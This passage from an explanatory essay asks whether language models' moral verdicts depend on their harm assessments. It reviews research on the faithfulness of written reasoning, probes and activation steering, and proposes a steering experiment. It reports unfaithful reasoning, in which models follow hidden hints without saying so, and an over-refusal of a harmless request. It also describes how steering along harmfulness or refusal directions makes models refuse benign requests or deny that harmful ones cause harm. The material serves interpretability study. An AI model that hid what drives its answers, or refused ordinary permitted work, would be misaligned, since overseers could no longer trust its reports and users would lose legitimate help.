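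They also compared models with one another, and found that the kinds of reasons a model gave before deciding better predicted how often it saved the larger group than the kinds it gave afterwards. They infer that reasoning written beforehand reflects the decision more accurately, but accept that they can't establish causality. The comparison covers each model's overall habits, so it can't show that a particular reason produced a particular decision.

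Models made different decisions depending on whether they gave their reasons before or after deciding, which complicates the use of reasoning as evidence. A model that has just written that five lives outweigh one will tend to continue with a decision that fits. Its reasoning may help explain that decision, but it is weak evidence about the verdict the model would have given immediately, so researchers can't simply use it to explain immediate verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* likewise found that how researchers ask for a judgement, including whether the verdict or the explanation comes first, reverses verdicts more than changes to the story do.

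#### Is the written reasoning accurate?

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments in which models' reasoning was unfaithful. Turpin et al. and Chen et al. put a hint about the answer in the question, and models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Boppana et al. found that a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

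Other results are more encouraging. Emmons and colleagues found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it used only one kind of hint. But models readily give verdicts like the one on the potter without reasoning first, so they probably don't need to reason about his story, and it is one of the less promising cases for relying on what they write.

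According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for reasoning to be faithful, information from the question must affect the answer, and only through the written reasoning. In the potter's case, the report about fumes should lead the model to write that the neighbours are at risk, and that statement should lead to a harsher verdict. If the model reaches its verdict directly from the story, it can still write a sensible paragraph about the neighbours that has no effect on the verdict.

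*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists some tests from earlier research that can detect such a shortcut, including asking for the answer without any reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and adding errors to it. The last is easy to adapt to harm. The researcher lets the model reason about the potter, changes "nobody is hurt" to "the neighbours are hurt", and has the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, the statement about harm probably did not produce it. If the verdict becomes harsher, the written statement can affect it, but the model may be treating the edited sentence as a new fact or keeping its verdict consistent with that sentence, as when it gives a harm rating just before a verdict.

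*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another check: changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. If a model excuses the potter because nobody is hurt, its verdict should become harsher when the fumes reach the neighbours. Conversely, if a model condemns him solely for using his wife's remains as tableware, and its reasoning treats the effect on other people as irrelevant, a finding about fumes should not change its verdict. If the verdict does change, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

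#### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers pay too much attention to verdicts. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference such as the majority opinion of online workers. They point out that reasonable people disagree on hard moral questions, so there is often no correct verdict to match. They would rather ask whether a model stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes.

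This is a good argument against scoring a model by how often it agrees with the majority. Someone who uses a model for advice also needs reasons to think about, particularly when they might dispute the verdict. But a two-part test doesn't score verdicts as right or wrong. It tests whether the verdict changes with the harm assessment, so the researcher doesn't need to decide what the potter should have done.

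Judging the quality of the reasoning can't replace this test either. A model can give an excellent argument that played no part in its verdict, just as a student can endorse a good reason for condemning Julie and Mark that didn't influence her own judgement. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the papers they surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on those justifications. They want researchers to combine the study of moral reasoning with tests of faithfulness.

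In their view, a model's justification is valuable only if it expresses considerations the model would treat as equally binding in similar situations. Testing whether a model treats harm this way requires more verdicts: one on the potter whose fumes reach his neighbours, one on the potter whose fumes don't, and one on a third potter who uses the same kiln with an ordinary glaze.

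## Looking for the harm assessment inside the model

Changing the model's harm assessment itself is a more direct test than changing the story, but a researcher first has to find the part of the model's internal activity that tracks harm.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token, and it computes its next word from the hidden state of the last token. A hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works.

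Suppose the hidden state averages (5, 2) over many stories in which somebody gets hurt and (1, 4) over many in which nobody does. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to classify a story as one kind or the other from its hidden state alone. Here the probe could choose the kind whose average is closer to that hidden state.

The difference between the two averages, (4, −2), is a *direction*. The researcher steers the model towards harm by adding this direction to the hidden state while the model processes a new story. This would change a harmless story's hidden state from (1, 3) to (5, 1), which is close to the harmful average, even though the story's words stay the same.

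If a probe works, the hidden state contains information about harm, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* describes models that had information about what kind of standard a phrase involved, such as morality or etiquette, but whose verdicts hardly depended on it. When asked to identify the kind of standard, the 14 models favoured the human annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In eight of the models, the researchers could also tell moral phrases from others by reading the hidden state. Removing the direction that carried this information reduced these models' preference for the morally better act by only a few per cent. Removing ten attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information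 from earlier tokens, reduced it by a fifth to a quarter.

### Harmful requests and refusals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a harm assessment in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, so any difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests could reflect either the harm or the coming refusal.

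Zhao and colleagues separated the two by studying the models' mistakes. Llama 3, for example, refused a harmless question about how to "strangle options to maximise my money". The models also accepted some harmful requests. The researchers compared the hidden states for these mistakes with those for correct responses, both at the end of the user's request and a few formatting tokens later, just before the model's reply.

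The hidden states at the end of the request mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful. The question about strangling options would belong with the harmless requests there, even though the model refused it. The hidden states just before the reply mostly grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a harmfulness direction from the first set of hidden states and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions were quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones 0).

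Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer of Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness direction also changed the models' answers about harm. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests the answer was normally "No", but steering along the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When they subtracted the harmfulness direction from harmful requests, the models began to answer "No".

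This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the models' answers about harm. It can't just make a model more agreeable, because the same steering makes the model refuse when nobody asks about harm. The contrast with the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions to different parts of the text. They added the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question. They added the refusal direction to all the text, including the question, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect.

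#### From requests to other people's acts

Two variations of the question, whether the request encouraged wrongdoing and whether it conflicted with ethical standards, come close to asking for a moral verdict. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed these answers to "Certainly" too.

These results don't establish that the models' moral verdicts depend on their harm assessments. The harmful requests included ones for help with stealing a car, which is wrong and illegal as well as harmful, and most of the harmless ones were everyday tasks. A direction calculated from the difference between the two sets could reflect wrongness as much as harm. If it does, steering along it would change both answers even if neither depended on the other.

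The questions were also about what a user wanted, whereas a two-part test is about something other people did. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a model could have learned to connect harm with its answers about requests without making the same connection when it judges what Julie and Mark did.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated what refusals and moral judgements each depend on. The main experiment used one model, OLMo-3 7B, and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson calculated three directions from collections of moral stories, fables and ethical scenarios, then copied activity along progressively more of these directions from one request in a pair to the other. As more activity was copied, the effect on the model's moral judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off at what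 a single harm direction could produce.

If this is right, the model's moral judgements draw on more than harm, so we should not expect steering harm to account for a whole verdict. The result comes from one small model, however. Llama 3.1's refusals, for example, depended on moral content more broadly. The experiment also again used requests, so it doesn't measure how much harm contributes to a verdict on a story.

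### Disgust and the link with harm

*Sparks of Rationality* used stories but manipulated disgust instead of harm. Its stories about impure acts include a one-sentence version of the dead dog case. The researchers induced disgust by describing the emotion in the prompt and by steering the models' hidden states. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

In all three families, disgust raised condemnation but mostly left the link between condemnation and harm ratings intact, particularly in models that reasoned before answering. The difference between prompting and steering varied between models. This variation is hard to interpret because, as *Sparks of Rationality* points out, the same steering strength can have different effects in different models.

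The link between harm and condemnation would survive just as well if harm had no effect on the verdict, so its survival is not evidence that harm produces it. Suppose a model rates three stories 1, 3 and 5 for harm and 2, 3 and 4 for condemnation. If disgust adds half a point of condemnation to every story, the correlation stays exactly the same, whether the harm assessment caused the original verdicts, the verdicts caused the harm assessment, or something else caused both.

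The effect of disgust on harm ratings would be more informative. If condemnation rose while harm ratings stayed the same, the extra condemnation probably did not come from a change in the harm assessment. If both rose, all three causal patterns would remain possible. But the planned comparisons in *Sparks of Rationality* tested the effect of disgust only on condemnation, so they can't separate these possibilities.

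Describing disgust in a model's prompt is a weaker test than steering the model towards disgust, because the model can work out from the description how a disgusted person would answer. In a gambling task from the same research, Qwen3 never gambled after a prompt to feel even mild fear, while steering it towards fear had a smaller effect that still varied with the stakes. Steering is also the better way to change a harm assessment, because a model prompted to assume that somebody was hurt could simply follow the instruction.

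### When an internal state counts as a harm assessment

Before steering along a supposed harm direction, a researcher needs to know that it tracks harm. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are writing about beliefs that a statement is true, but their conditions also make sense for an assessment of harm.

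*Accuracy* requires the state to match the facts in clear cases. This is hard to establish because other properties often coincide with the one that matters. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A harm probe could make the same mistake by responding to the word "hurt" in "nobody was hurt".

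A harm probe could instead be detecting wrongness, since most harmful acts in a typical dataset are also wrong. The test cases should therefore include harm without wrongdoing, such as losing a fair game of chess, and wrongdoing without harm, such as secretly reading a friend's diary. If the probe gives a high reading for the diary and a low one for the chess game, it is detecting wrongness rather than harm.

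*Coherence* means the state should not change when only the wording does. It should be about as high for "the fumes damaged the neighbours' lungs" as for "the neighbours' lungs suffered damage from the fumes", and low if the fumes did no damage. Because harm comes in degrees, the state also shouldn't fall when another neighbour becomes ill. These tests can only rule out candidates, because a measure of wrongness might pass them all.

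*Uniformity* requires the same internal state to work for different subjects. Zhao and colleagues found only limited uniformity when they calculated a separate direction for each category of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

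The differences affected how well steering worked. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction made Qwen2 deny the harm every time at the best layer. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32 per cent of the time, and subtracting an average of all the categories' directions did so 52 per cent of the time. A direction calculated from stories about injuries might therefore fail to capture damage to a relationship between siblings. But the direction for adult content also worked every time on these requests, so a probe trained on requests might give a high harm reading for Julie and Mark's story just because it involves sex.

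A probe alone can't test the *use* condition. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model uses that state as a belief, it should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Likewise, if a researcher steers a model's internal state towards representing harm while it processes the story about the potter and his kiln, the model should become more likely to suggest that the neighbours see a doctor.

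The state need not also affect moral verdicts to count as a harm assessment. A person can believe that a boxer was hurt, call a doctor for him and still think that nobody did wrong. If researchers counted a state as a harm assessment only when it changed the model's verdicts, the claim that verdicts depend on harm assessments would be true by definition. They should first show that the model uses the state to answer practical questions, such as who needs help, and then test separately whether the state affects its verdicts.

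### Steering harm alone

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed 14 models' answers to a moral questionnaire. The steering used directions that represented moral foundations, which are broad types of moral concern such as care and purity.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found that steering a model along one direction can affect its reasoning about rules and its reasoning about consequences differently. In a Qwen model, steering shifted the answers in permissive examples about rules by 1.11 in log-odds, roughly tripling the odds of one answer over the other. It shifted the answers in permissive examples about consequences by 0.41 the opposite way. A direction that only made the model stricter or more lenient should have shifted both the same way.

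None of these studies steered a model's representation of harm in a harmless-taboo story and then measured its judgments of both harm and wrongness. That experiment would give the most direct evidence on whether a model's verdict depends on its harm assessment.

The main difficulty is changing a model's assessment of harm without also changing its general sense of good and bad. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found one direction in each of its 14 models that shifted judgements of moral acts, of manners and prudence, and of how good a thing was. If a supposed harm direction contained much of this general direction, steering along it would make the model judge the potter's breakfasts more harmful, more wrong and uglier.

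To isolate harm, the researcher could start with blameless accidents, such as a branch that falls on a walker or lands beside her. The difference between the two versions includes harm but no wrongdoing. The researcher would also need examples that are bad but hurt nobody, such as an ugly mural or a weak argument, and would remove from the harm direction anything it shares with the direction for these examples. Little of the harm direction may remain. In the same 14 models, the attention heads that affected moral verdicts also affected judgements about good or bad things happening to a person, even when nobody's conduct was in question.

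The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Check the direction on new cases, including negations, fair defeats and harmless wrongs.
2. Add it to the hidden states while the model processes the taboo story, but not while it processes the question.
3. Ask in separate conversations how harmful the act was and how wrong.
4. Also ask how ugly the act was and how expensive, to detect effects that have nothing to do with harm.
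5. Repeat this at several strengths, with random directions of the same length, and with a story about an ordinary act.

Steering needs to be tested at several strengths, because too much can disrupt a model and leave its verdicts with little meaning. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that when Qwen3 was steered very strongly towards fear, its choices became less responsive to how much each gamble was worth.

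| Harm rating | Wrongness rating | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The verdict depends at least partly on the harm assessment |
| Rises | Stays the same | The verdict on this act does not depend on the harm assessment |
| Stays the same | Rises | The direction tracks condemnation, or the model is repeating the story's claim that nobody was hurt |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The steering failed, so the result says nothing about dependence |

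If both ratings rise, the researcher can infer that the verdict depends on harm only if the ratings for ugliness and expense stay about the same and steering along random directions has no similar effect. If only the harm rating rises, the researcher can compare the result with the story about the ordinary act. If the same steering made the model harsher about a man who plays loud music at night but not about the potter, its verdicts would depend on harm in ordinary cases, but its verdict on the taboo would have another basis.

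When only the wrongness rating rises, the question about real life can help show whether the harm assessment also changed. If the harm rating stays at 8 but the model now rates it much more likely that a real widower would regret what he did, the steering did change an assessment of harm, and the first question did not detect it.

#### Taking harm away

Steering the model towards harm tests whether more harm would make its verdict harsher. It doesn't explain why the model condemned the act in the first place, just as reminding people about possible harms did not explain most of their condemnation. The researcher has to steer away from harm to explain the original verdict.

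Suppose the potter's story receives 8 for harm and 62 for wrongness, and these ratings rise to 60 and 80 after the researcher adds a sentence in which he learns that his kiln's fumes damage the neighbours' lungs. The researcher keeps that sentence and steers the model to lower its harm assessment until the harm rating returns to 8. If the wrongness rating returns to 62, the sentence made the verdict harsher by changing the harm assessment. If it stays at 80, the sentence affected the verdict in some other way, for example because people usually condemn anyone who releases fumes. If it falls to 65, the harm assessment accounts for about 15 points of the 18-point increase in wrongness.

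The same method can test the original wrongness rating of 62. A model may rate the harm of the breakfasts at 8 because the story rules out harm, while its hidden state still resembles those for harmful acts. It would then be a little like the students who stopped mentioning harm when an interviewer insisted there was none, but still expected it. The researcher could steer the hidden state away from harm until it matched the one for an ordinary breakfast. If the wrongness rating fell to 20, most of the condemnation would have depended on a harm assessment that the stated harm rating did not reveal. If it stayed near 62, and the same steering lowered the wrongness ratings of ordinary harmful acts, the model would be condemning the potter for something other than harm.

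A researcher should also steer along a direction for wrongness and see whether the harm rating changes. If it does, and steering along the harm direction doesn't change the verdict, the model is probably inferring harm from wrongness. Harm and wrongness could also each influence the other, as Schein and Gray believe they do in people, and the researcher could then compare the sizes of the two effects.

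These experiments require access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can run them only on models whose developers release the weights. Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings from models with seven or eight billion parameters may not apply to larger ones. Developers of the most capable commercial models would have to run the experiments themselves or give others access.
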